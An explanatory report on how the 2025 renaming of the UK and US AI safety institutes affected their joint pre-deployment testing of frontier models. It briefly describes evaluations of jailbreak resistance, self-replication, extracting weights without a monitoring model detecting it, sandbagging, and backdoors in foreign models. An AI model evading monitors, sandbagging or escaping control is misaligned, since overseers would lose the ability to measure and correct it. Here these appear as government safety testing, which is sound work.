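# How the 2025 renaming of the US and UK AI safety institutes affected their joint testing of AI models

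## The two institutes and their testing partnership up to January 2025

The United Kingdom and the United States each run a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. Each body began in November 2023 as an "AI Safety Institute", and in April 2024 the two governments agreed to test models together. The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, under a new US president. Their earlier work is the baseline for judging whether the joint testing suffered and whether the renaming had anything to do with it. By January 2025, the last full month in which both had their original names, the institutes had a written agreement and had published two reports on models they had tested together before release.

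### Two testers without legal powers

The British institute (UK AISI, initials that fit both of its names) grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team that ministers announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. On 2 November 2023, at the close of an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government made the taskforce permanent and renamed it the AI Safety Institute, within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out a wide brief. Evaluators would examine "dual-use" capabilities, meaning skills such as biology or hacking that serve attackers as well as legitimate users. They would also examine harms to society such as bias and manipulation, the strength of a model's safeguards, and abilities that might let a system escape human control.

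The UK AI Safety Institute did carry out work on society. Its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) describes an experiment in which staff asked a language model for career advice on behalf of invented teenagers. The model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time for a teenager who liked French and History and had affluent parents, but only 13% of the time for one with the same interests and less affluent parents.

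The U.S. Department of Commerce announced the American institute (US AISI) the same week, in *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023). The department would set it up through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), its agency for measurement and technical standards, to help carry out duties that President Joe Biden had just assigned to the department in an executive order on AI. Standards were a larger part of US AISI's remit than of the British institute's. US AISI was to help develop them for the safety, security and testing of models and for authenticating AI-generated content. The department planned from the first day for US AISI to coordinate with the British institute.

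Neither institute could make a developer hand over a model. UK AISI's founding paper described it as "not a regulator", and it had no responsibility for release decisions. Its access depended on a pledge by leading companies to give the earlier taskforce priority access to their systems. Ministers said they would seek to extend this pledge to the institute. At the time of the summit, The Independent reported that the companies had voluntarily agreed to testing before release, and that Sunak thought binding requirements would probably be needed later.

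American law went a little further on paper. Biden's order required companies developing powerful models to disclose safety test results (Henshall, 2024, *U.S., U.K. Announce Partnership to Safety Test AI Models*), but a company can do that without letting government testers use the model. In October 2024 Biden followed the order with a national security memorandum, whose key phrase, quoted by the Center for Health Security (2024), was "voluntary unclassified pre-deployment safety testing". According to FedScoop, the memorandum gave US AISI 180 days to pursue preliminary tests of at least two frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at the time) before their public release. This instruction bound the institute but left companies free to decline.

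### What counts as a joint test

In pre-deployment testing, a developer gives an outside body access to a model for a limited period so that it can test the model before release. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) described their 2024 tests in their technical report on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Staff first ran a trial set of tasks and reviewed the results by hand to find faults in the set-up that made the model seem weaker than it was. They then adjusted prompts and software, ran the full set, and gave the developer their initial findings before the release date. The institutes acknowledged that testers with a short window will miss tricks that users have months to find. The released model may also differ from the version tested.

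Two governments can test the same model jointly or in parallel. In a joint test, they plan the work together and report it under both names. In a parallel test, each runs its own evaluation and reports separately, or only to the developer. Outsiders can count joint tests, but parallel tests may leave no public trace, so a fall in the number of joint reports does not prove that the two sides have stopped testing the same models.

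The 2024 joint tests were less integrated than the word "joint" suggests. Each institute ran its own experiments, but they worked together on method and on interpreting the findings. The news service MLex put "joint" in inverted commas and described the testing as parallel in *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024).

### The 2024 memorandum

US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and British Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024, with immediate effect. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) lists what the institutes intended to do under it:

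- develop a shared approach to evaluating models, including methods, infrastructure and processes;
- carry out at least one joint testing exercise on a publicly accessible model;
- collaborate on technical safety research;
- explore exchanges of staff;
- share information across the breadth of their work, "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts".

Both institutes depended on AI companies for access to models, and a company's contract with one institute could limit what that institute shared with the other.

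Donelan listed the same five activities in a written statement to the House of Commons, the UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024). The UK AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*, a one-sentence notice on its website, adds an agreement to "share model access", which is in neither the government's list nor Donelan's statement. If the signed text has such a clause, it would be the most valuable term in the document, since it would let each institute get access to models through the other. The notice gives no detail on how this would work.

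The signed text of the 2024 memorandum does not appear to be public. The British government published a note that "summarises key elements" of it, and the American side issued a press release. The memorandum is most likely a political commitment rather than a legally binding one, because the published wording expresses only intentions ("the Institutes intend to") and governments ordinarily use memoranda of understanding for promises that they do not mean a court to enforce. However, the summary contains no express statement on legal force, whereas the UK government's later *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* is expressly "voluntary, not legally binding". The summary also gives no end date, so nothing in the published terms would have made the memorandum lapse when an institute changed its name.

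The two governments described the partnership's scope broadly. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, Raimondo promised work on "the full spectrum of risks", including those to national security and to society at large.

According to NIST, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in October and November 2024. Llama is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. The institutes used three public benchmarks, including one for school-level mathematics and one for performance in fourteen languages, and their technical experts met weekly. They wanted to learn how to run a benchmark jointly, and they acknowledged that two of the three benchmarks were probably too easy to separate good models from better ones. This was probably the exercise on a publicly accessible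 model that the memorandum had promised, although neither government seems to have said so. The two better-known tests of 2024 don't fit that description because both were of models that the public could not yet use.

### The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic

US AISI secured access to unreleased models in August 2024 by signing separate memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced that US AISI would receive major new models from each company before and after public release, and would do research with them on evaluating and reducing risks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the agreements as not legally binding.

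UK AISI had a small role. US AISI planned to offer the companies feedback on possible safety improvements "in close collaboration with its partners" at UK AISI, but the announcement mentions no British right of access to the models. UK AISI still relied on its own dealings with the companies for access, so either institute could in principle lose a developer's cooperation while the other kept it.

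### The tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The institutes published the results of their first joint test, of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 19 November 2024. Anthropic had released the model on 22 October. The results of the second test, of OpenAI's reasoning model o1, came out on 18 December, thirteen days after the model's release. For each test, each institute posted a summary on its own website, and the two published a long technical report with both names on the cover.

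Most of the figures below come from the two NIST summaries, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. Scores in brackets are the best among the reference models, models already on the market that the institutes tested for comparison.

| Domain | Who tested, and on what | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | US AISI, 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
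| Cyber | UK AISI, "apprentice"-level tasks from a set of 47 | 36% (29%) | 36% or 46% (46%) |
| Software and AI development | US AISI, improving machine-learning models | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| Software and AI development | UK AISI, software engineering | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| Biology | US AISI, multiple-choice research questions | Level with reference models, mostly well below human experts | Level with the best reference models |
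| Biology | UK AISI | Results withheld | Results withheld |
| Safeguards | US AISI, public jailbreaks | Safeguards failed in most cases | Not among the test domains |
| Safeguards | UK AISI, public and private jailbreaks | Safeguards failed routinely | Not among the test domains |

There are two figures for o1 because the summary gives its score on the British apprentice-level tasks as 36%, while the technical report on o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) gives it as 46%. The 36% may be a copying error, since Sonnet had the same score a month earlier.

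The scores can be compared within each test, but hardly between the two. The four reference models in the o1 test had all been examined in the Sonnet test. The best of them scored 46% on the apprentice tasks in December, but none had a reported score above 36% in November. A change of set-up or a different selection of models for that task set might explain the difference. The early version of o1 also had trouble calling software tools, which led the testers to redesign their agents (the software that lets a model act in a series of steps).

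US AISI relied heavily on public benchmarks, while UK AISI had privately developed tasks, including 32 of its 47 cyber challenges, which could not have been in a model's training data unless they had leaked. For o1, experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped US AISI with the cyber tests, and experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biological ones. UK AISI published no biology results from either joint test, so the joint reports showed only part of what the institutes had found.

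Both technical reports carry a disclaimer that the test results do not indicate whether a model is safe or fit for release. OpenAI acknowledged the government tests in its own safety report on o1 but left out the results.

### Five measures, as of January 2025

Five things show whether the partnership continued and in what form: the risks the institutes tested for, their staff, their written agreements, their access to models, and the joint work they published.

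The joint tests already leaned towards security before the renamings. They covered hacking, biology, the ability to write software and improve AI systems, and (for Sonnet only) resistance to misuse. Neither test covered bias or other harms to society, although Raimondo had spoken of the full spectrum of risks. The British institute dealt with those harms in its own programme. Biden's security memorandum likewise directed US AISI towards cyber, biological and chemical risks and left nuclear ones to the Energy Department, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). A later focus on security in joint testing would therefore be weak evidence that the renamings had changed anything.

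Information on staff numbers is less complete. The UK AI Safety Institute reported 23 technical researchers in February 2024 and hoped to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year. By May it had more than 30, according to its *Fourth progress report*, and had announced an office in San Francisco. These figures give only a rough idea of its size in January 2025. A year after Biden's order, the U.S. Department of Commerce said it had "established, staffed and stood up" the US institute, but did not give a headcount in that statement. Elizabeth Kelly was the US institute's first director.

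The written agreements were the 2024 memorandum between the governments and the two American agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Although access was voluntary in both countries, both institutes tested Sonnet and o1 before their public release. The published joint work consisted of those two tests and the three-country exercise on Llama. In their summaries of the Sonnet and o1 tests, the institutes wrote that they planned to "iterate and expand" their evaluations in further exercises.

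## February 2025: Britain's AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute

The British institute changed its name first. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the Labour government's Technology Secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that he was renaming the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said its work would stay the same, although his department announced that day that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's published research plans mostly support his claim. They dropped bias and made crime a separate field, but kept every field that UK AISI had tested jointly with US AISI in 2024.

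### The week of the Paris summit

Three days before Kyle's speech, the British and American governments declined to sign the declaration of the AI Action Summit in Paris, a successor to the Bletchley Park meeting. The declaration called for an "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" approach to AI, and 61 countries and regional blocs signed it, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington.

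The two governments had different reasons for refusing. American officials reportedly disliked the declaration's emphasis on multilateralism and references to inclusivity and diversity. A British spokesperson said it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes Downing Street's denial that it was following Washington: "This isn't about the US." Britain did sign the summit's separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body on AI and society, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what in the declaration the government disagreed with.

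Kyle himself linked the refusal to the renaming. In a broadcast interview that Brooksl reported, he said that he was very concerned about the national security issues raised by the most advanced AI, and that the Paris text had not addressed them. His explanation is at least consistent with the government's later decision to put "Security" in the name of its testing body.

### Additions to the institute's work

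The main new measure in the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, was a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The team would study crimes including fraud and the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. Earlier that month, ministers had said they would make it illegal to own AI tools optimised for producing such images.

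In an early example of this testing, the institute's staff and government partners wrote requests for technical help with crimes, such as how to embezzle from a company without alerting its auditors. They reworded the requests to make a large dataset and put them to a variety of models. A language model then graded each answer as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. The test measured whether models complied in a single text exchange, so it could not show whether the answers would make a criminal more effective. In July 2025 the institute was still advertising for someone to lead its criminal misuse work, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025).

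The press release also announced a partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's science organisation, to assess the risks of frontier AI. The institute would also work with the national security community, including the National Cyber Security Centre and the Laboratory for AI Security Research. At least some of this work was already under way. In a letter of 24 February to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) listed it among work that would "continue" and said the institute's scientists were collaborating closely with the defence laboratory.

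Kyle's speech, *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, included a further change that the press release did not mention. He said he had instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". UK AISI's founding paper had already covered openly released models, so the new part was testing models regardless of their country of origin. Kyle praised American companies for taking security seriously and mentioned the recent surprise of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. In the broadcast interview, he said that Britain was "now starting" to test models from around the world.

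Kyle also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using its Claude models in public services and research. The agreement came from a different part of government, the new Sovereign AI unit, and did not set terms for testing. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in the press release that the company would keep working closely with the institute on evaluating AI capabilities.

### The wording on bias and freedom of speech

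Kyle and his department described the exclusion in several ways. The best-known version is the press release's statement that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In his letter to Onwurah, Kyle widened this to "issues such as bias or freedom of speech", which leaves open what else is excluded. He told the Munich audience that the institute's staff were not looking into freedom of speech or "deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), a written statement to Parliament also dated 24 February, has the mildest wording, that the team's work "doesn't centre on" these matters.

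These versions set priorities without forbidding the institute to study bias. In the letter and the statement, Kyle said his department would instead address bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of ways to reduce bias and discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, meaning checks that organisations are adopting AI safely and responsibly.

Ruling out freedom of speech was strange, because it had not been among the institute's evaluation priorities. The founding paper listed disinformation, manipulation and effects on democracy, which touch on speech, but not freedom of speech itself. The phrase makes more sense as reassurance to people who suspected AI safety bodies of policing opinion. US Vice President Vance had just told the Paris summit that American AI would not become a tool for "authoritarian censorship".

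In *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, Meyer (2025) wrote that the revised mission appeared to be part of a British strategy of "falling into lockstep" with President Donald Trump. The timing and the phrase about speech partly support this view. However, Kyle also gave a reason unrelated to Washington, telling the Munich conference that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly risen over the previous 18 months. Models had reached PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions in 2024, and testers had found ways around the safeguards of every model they examined. American politics may well explain how ministers worded the announcement, but it explains the security work less well, because the institute was already doing much of that work under the previous British government and while Joe Biden was president.

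### Research plans before and after

Kyle said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change". Comparing the institute's research plans from before and after the renaming is one way to check that claim. The earlier plans are in its founding paper of November 2023 and its evaluation plan of February 2024, and the later ones are in *Our Research Agenda*, which the trade association techUK (2025) summarised on 6 May 2025.

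| Subject | Plans of 2023–24 | Agenda of May 2025 | In the joint tests of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chemistry and biology | Yes | Yes, as "dual-use science" | Biology only |
| Strength of safeguards | Yes | Yes | Claude 3.5 Sonnet only |
| Autonomous systems and loss of control | Yes | Yes | In part, through software and AI development tasks |
| Crime other than hacking | Not a separate field | Yes | No |
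| Manipulation and persuasion | Yes | Yes, as "human influence" | No |
| Wider effects on society | Yes | Yes, as "societal resilience" | No |
| Bias and discrimination | Yes | Not among the six risk domains | No |

Some early press coverage wrongly suggested that the institute would stop working on loss of control. Meyer wrote that it no longer appeared to be focusing on the potential for "AI running amok", and Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* described it as now dedicated to countering cyber threats. The press release left room for such readings because it did not mention loss of control. But Kyle said in his speech that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and that losing control of advanced systems would be "catastrophic".

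The May agenda describes 50 tasks that the institute had built to measure the skills an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet. In one task, the system must extract a model's trained parameters while completing a legitimate job, without a second model detecting this. Researchers also planned tests for "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs badly so that evaluators underestimate it. The February 2024 plan had already promised evaluations of self-replication, so on this point the institute was continuing work it had started under its old name.

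The institute also continued its research on society and added work on societal resilience, which the agenda labels a new activity for 2025. This work covers people's overreliance on AI, instability in markets where many AI agents interact, threats to the economy from changes in the labour market, and the mass spread of AI-generated content. As part of its research on human influence, the institute planned laboratory studies of persuasion and of the emotional bonds users form with chatbots. In one study, people and chatbots play a game in which a detective must work out from conversation whether another player is lying about their gender.

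Career advice is one example of what changed. In the experiment published in 2024, staff tested whether a model gave poorer teenagers different advice from richer ones. The 2025 agenda again proposes to study AI career advice, along with advice on health and relationships, but it now asks whether the advice improves or harms users' wellbeing, not whether different groups are treated unequally.

Officials also gave the surviving societal work less prominence. The agenda's opening summary of the "most serious emerging risks" lists cyber, chemical and biological risks, criminal misuse and autonomous systems, but does not mention society. A minister's answer to a parliamentary question in October 2025 has the same list (Lloyd, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). Yet the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published under the new name, has separate chapters on loss of control and on societal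 impacts. It also reports results on simplified AI research tasks, which are related to the software and AI development tests of 2024.

For the partnership with the Americans, then, the British change of remit removed nothing that the two institutes had tested together.

### Staff, leadership and money

Kyle told the Munich conference that Britain had the world's largest government team for understanding AI capabilities and risks, but he gave no headcount. In June 2026, the AI Security Institute reported more than 100 technical staff on its web page, up from about 30 researchers in May 2024. The two figures are too far apart in time to show how much of the growth came in 2025.

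The institute's leadership is better evidence of continuity. Ian Hogarth, who had chaired the body since it was a taskforce, was still its chair when the name changed and appears on the 2026 page. That page also lists Chris Summerfield, the Oxford neuroscientist whom the institute put in charge of societal-impact research in 2024. It names Adam Beaumont, formerly of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, as interim director. Henry de Zoete had become permanent director by that September, when the Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to him.

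The first new money under the new name was a £5 million fund, which the UK government opened in March 2025 for outside research on subjects such as preventing the misuse of AI and protecting critical systems from failure. In June, the government's Spending Review gave the institute £240 million, as Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported. The UK government's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs* lists the same sum among research allocations for the four financial years from 2026/27, which is £60 million a year if it covers all four evenly. The allocation does not show what the institute spent in 2025, but ministers who wanted to wind down the testing of AI models would have been unlikely to commit this money.

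Osborne Clarke's *Government to invest over £2 billion in the UK's AI ecosystem* (2025) reported that the institute would receive the £240 million as it separated from government to become an arm's-length body. This looks like a mistake, or a plan that ministers did not carry out, because Civil Service World described the institute as a directorate of DSIT, and the institute's 2026 page still places it inside the department.

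### Had the name caught up with the work?

The government argued that the old name had given the public the wrong idea. Kyle said in the broadcast interview that he wanted to be "honest with the public about the work we're actually doing", and described seeing staff test models for chemical, biological and radiological dangers. In his written statement, he called security risks the priorities the team had "always focussed on". Hogarth also said the institute had focused on security from the start.

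This view has considerable merit. The founding paper included both safety and security in the institute's scope, and the UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* shows that ministers in 2023 already thought other national and international processes were better suited to dealing with bias and discrimination. That document concerned the summit's agenda, not the institute's, but it divides the work in the same way. The institute may already have been giving bias less attention by February 2024, when staff wrote that they would build on their study of it by focusing on psychological effects and on how AI affects what people believe.

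DSIT overstated its case, however, when a spokesperson claimed in UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a downgrade of ethics standards* (2025) that bias and freedom of speech "have never been priorities for the Institute". The claim is wrong about bias, which was among the evaluation priorities in the founding paper. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* promised that the institute would explore all the risks, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to a complete loss of control. Researchers then ran and published experiments on bias, including one in which image generators asked for "a poor white person" sometimes produced people with predominantly non-white faces. According to Meyer, the institute had also invited grant applications on how AI might reinforce social biases.

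Critics focused on that loss. Birtwistle gave his fullest statement in Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, where he said he was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias out of the institute's scope, and that it was unclear who would deal with it instead. He also saw a need to understand AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact argued that if government stopped asking what data companies used to train their models, it would leave those decisions to the most powerful internet platforms.

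Kyle's letter, written ten days later, only partly answered the question of who would take over. As he described them, neither the Fairness Innovation Challenge nor the assurance work involves government scientists testing the newest models for bias, often before release. UK AISI was unusually well placed to do that testing. The May agenda partly met Birtwistle's concern about jobs by including changes in the labour market, but its list of large-scale risks does not include inequality or the environment. The critics were right that the institute had narrowed its remit, but it had dropped roughly one subject and had not abandoned safety for security.

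### Defence and independence

The AI Now Institute, an American research group, objected to UK AISI's choice of partners. Its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf (2025), took the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the British government was turning to frontier AI for defence and national security. She argued that such use is dangerous in itself because the models have cyber vulnerabilities and an adversary may be able to extract sensitive training data. She welcomed the possibility that UK AISI might investigate these weaknesses, but feared that superficial checks "under the banner of security" would clear the systems before they were ready. She wanted evaluators insulated from partnerships with industry.

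Kyle told Onwurah that the institute and the defence laboratory were assessing the dual-use scientific capabilities of advanced AI. This differs from certifying a model for military use, and the institute had said from its founding that it would not designate any system as safe. Links with the security world already existed in 2023, when national security experts sat on the taskforce's advisory board.

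Her point about industry is stronger. The institute depended on companies' goodwill to see models before release, and the government announced the renaming and a commercial partnership with one of those companies in the same press release. No document from February 2025 explains how the government would keep the testing and commercial relationships separate.

### The United States in the British documents

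None of the four British documents of February 2025 (the press release, the speech, the letter and the written statement) mentions US AISI or the 2024 memorandum. The speech and the statement mention the United States only as the home of companies that take security seriously. Kyle said in Munich that the government could not publicly discuss the results of its wider model testing but would share them "with our allies", whom he did not name.

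At the time, the omission left room for doubt about the partnership. Thian asked in *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* what would become of cross-border work on AI safety and the international network of AI safety institutes, which had formed only the previous November. But the announcement was aimed at British voters and a security conference, so there was no particular reason to restate a technical agreement in it.

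In its May 2025 research agenda, the institute names the US government, alongside the rest of the British government and national security partners, as a main recipient of its findings. It places the international network second, as a group with which it would "engage broadly". The agenda's list of partners does not include US AISI, which was renamed about a month later.

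## January to July 2025: the US institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

A new US president took office in January 2025, more than four months before the AI Safety Institute was renamed. Between January and May, he revoked the executive order behind the institute's work, its first director left, and it nearly lost much of its staff. The renaming cannot have caused these events, because they came first. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He kept the main security tests it had shared with the British and gave it new work on foreign AI and foreign regulation.

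### The order revoked and the director gone

President Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. The revocation did not abolish US AISI (Meyer, 2025, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*).

Three days later Trump signed a replacement, which calls for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", according to the official text in the Federal Register's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The new order told White House officials to write an action plan for AI and to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order, according to the extract in the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. That review almost certainly included US AISI. Experts had already expected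 Trump's AI strategy to put less weight on discrimination and more on the workforce and cybersecurity, according to Government Technology.

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left on 5 February after overseeing its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The administration had not yet said what it planned to do with the institute, but she called its future "bright" in a LinkedIn post quoted in Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025). The American delegation to the Paris summit the following week did not include the institute's staff. Laurie Locascio, the director of its parent agency, NIST, had stepped down at the start of the year. When the British institute changed its name on 14 February, neither the American institute nor NIST had a permanent director.

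### Staff cuts, feared and real

On 19 February, Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people, including 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half the staff of the CHIPS programme, which subsidises semiconductor manufacturing and research. Meyer put NIST's workforce at roughly 3,400, so the plan would have removed about one in seven employees.

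The administration was targeting employees on probation, typically those in their first year of federal service. US AISI was so new that most of its staff were on probation, and Axios described the institute as "gutted". Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) was more cautious, reporting that the institute's staff "could" be affected. It said some employees had been told verbally that they would lose their jobs, but officials had not settled the scope of the cuts.

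Outside groups protested immediately. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, told Meyer that the savings would be trivial and that the country would lose its "eyes and ears" for nuclear and biological risks from AI. The reported plan also fit poorly with Lutnick's testimony at his Senate confirmation hearing a few weeks earlier. He praised NIST's AI scientists and said he wanted the United States to set AI standards that the world would follow, with a light touch, as it had in cybersecurity.

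The dismissals on 3 March were much smaller. NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, 42 of them in the CHIPS offices, and Axios (2025) reported that none were technical staff. Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) gives the same totals but describes the 42 as people hired under the CHIPS Act, which let NIST recruit scientific and engineering specialists as well as other professionals. This casts slight doubt on the claim that no technical staff lost their jobs. Still, the people who ran US AISI's tests probably kept theirs, and Axios later wrote that the institute had narrowly avoided major cuts.

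Far more people left NIST over the rest of the year. AIP reported that more than 700 left in 2025, only about 80 of them through the government's deferred resignation scheme, which kept employees on full salary for some months after they agreed to resign. Kevin Stine, who directs NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, also put the agency's losses at more than 700 positions. CyberScoop reported that his laboratory had lost about 89 employees, nearly a quarter of its staff, and had 289 remaining. According to Cybersecurity Dive, NIST's Computer Security Division had 95 federal employees in February 2025 and lost more than a fifth of them after offers of early retirement and severance payments.

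There seems to be no comparable public figure for US AISI, and NIST's totals are consistent with anything from slight to severe losses there. The totals still matter for CAISI's later work because Lutnick told CAISI to develop standards with the laboratory that had just lost so many people.

### New terms for research partners

By the end of March, NIST had rewritten the cooperative research and development agreement that outside scientists sign to work with US AISI. According to a Wired report summarised by Smith (2025) in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science*, NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of these scientists and told them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". The previous agreement had encouraged researchers to look for bias and discrimination in models' outputs.

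Smith, who teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, objected that discrimination by AI systems can be measured and has nothing to do with ideology. She and her colleagues had given ChatGPT text in ten varieties of English. The model's replies to the other varieties showed 9% lower comprehension and 25% more demeaning content than its replies to standard American and British English. In a separate study of image generators, 16% of the pictures of financial analysts included women, who hold 43.9% of those jobs in the United States.

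Both governments moved away from this kind of research within about two months, but in different ways. British ministers said bias was outside their institute's focus. The Americans kept the word "bias" but gave it a new meaning, taken almost verbatim from Trump's January order, which makes it fairly clear that the policy came from the White House. NIST had also removed "AI safety" from its list of skills before the institute was renamed. These changes probably had little effect on joint testing, since the tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 had not covered bias.

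The administration nearly kept the word "Safety" in the institute's name. On 29 May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported, citing two sources, that the administration would announce that name within days. One source had seen an early draft of the press release, which gave the body largely the same responsibilities as before, including international work. If the draft was genuine, officials had decided to keep most of the institute's functions before they settled on a name without "Safety".

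### Lutnick's statement of 3 June

Lutnick announced the final name five days later. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations" had been passed off as national security and promised that "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." The charge was odd because US AISI had no power to censor or regulate anyone. Although he promised companies freedom from standards, Lutnick said in the same passage that CAISI would keep commercial AI systems secure to "our national security standards".

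CAISI would stay within NIST and be industry's "primary point of contact" in the federal government for testing AI systems and researching their security. OpenAI had asked for something similar in March, when it proposed turning the institute into a "single, efficient 'front door'" to the government. OpenAI, one of the two companies that had given US AISI early access to models, therefore wanted the institute to continue.

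CAISI was to write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and to help companies develop voluntary standards. US AISI's brief had also covered authenticating AI-generated content, and Kelly had spoken in March 2024 of marking such content so people could tell it from real content, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*. Lutnick did not mention authenticating AI-generated content.

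CAISI would make voluntary agreements with AI developers and private evaluators, but Lutnick did not say what would happen to the existing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's later *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said that the parties had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan. OpenAI and Anthropic had thus kept cooperating with the institute.

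CAISI would lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The word "demonstrable" suggests less interest in more speculative dangers such as loss of human control, although "such as" leaves the list open. Lutnick left out the term "pre-deployment", which Biden's security memorandum had used. He did not rule out testing before release, and NIST's later announcement expressly provided for it.

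Two of the six functions in the statement concern other countries' AI. CAISI was to compare the capabilities of American and "adversary" systems, track the adoption of foreign AI and assess the state of international competition. It was also to look for security flaws and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, including backdoors (hidden features that let an outsider control a system or change its behaviour). This was the largest addition to the institute's technical work.

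CAISI would develop and run evaluations with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies. US AISI had already worked this way in the o1 test.

**Opposition to foreign regulation.** CAISI was also to represent American interests abroad, "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and help to ensure American "dominance" of international AI standards. Nextgov called this a new international focus, although the institute had already considered American business interests under Biden, when it talked to allied governments about giving companies a level playing field across countries. But Lutnick described no cooperation with allies and did not mention the British institute, the 2024 memorandum or the international network of AI safety institutes. The international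 work in the earlier draft had been replaced by opposing other countries' rules.

### The tasks in the AI Action Plan

On 23 July 2025, the White House published the action plan that Trump had ordered in January. It named CAISI in more than a dozen recommendations (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025, archived by AGORA). CAISI had looked close to collapse in February, but it now had a part in most of the government's technical work on AI security.

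CAISI's main task was to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. Trump's plan covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, a longer list than Lutnick's. Biden's memorandum had left nuclear risks to the Energy Department, but Trump's plan had CAISI lead the evaluations and work with agencies that had relevant expertise. The White House reasoned that because American companies were ahead, adversaries would soon have any dangerous capabilities found in their models. This gave even an administration that disliked regulating American models a strong reason to test them.

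Several tasks concerned China and other rivals:

- CAISI would test Chinese frontier models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party talking points, and publish the results where appropriate.
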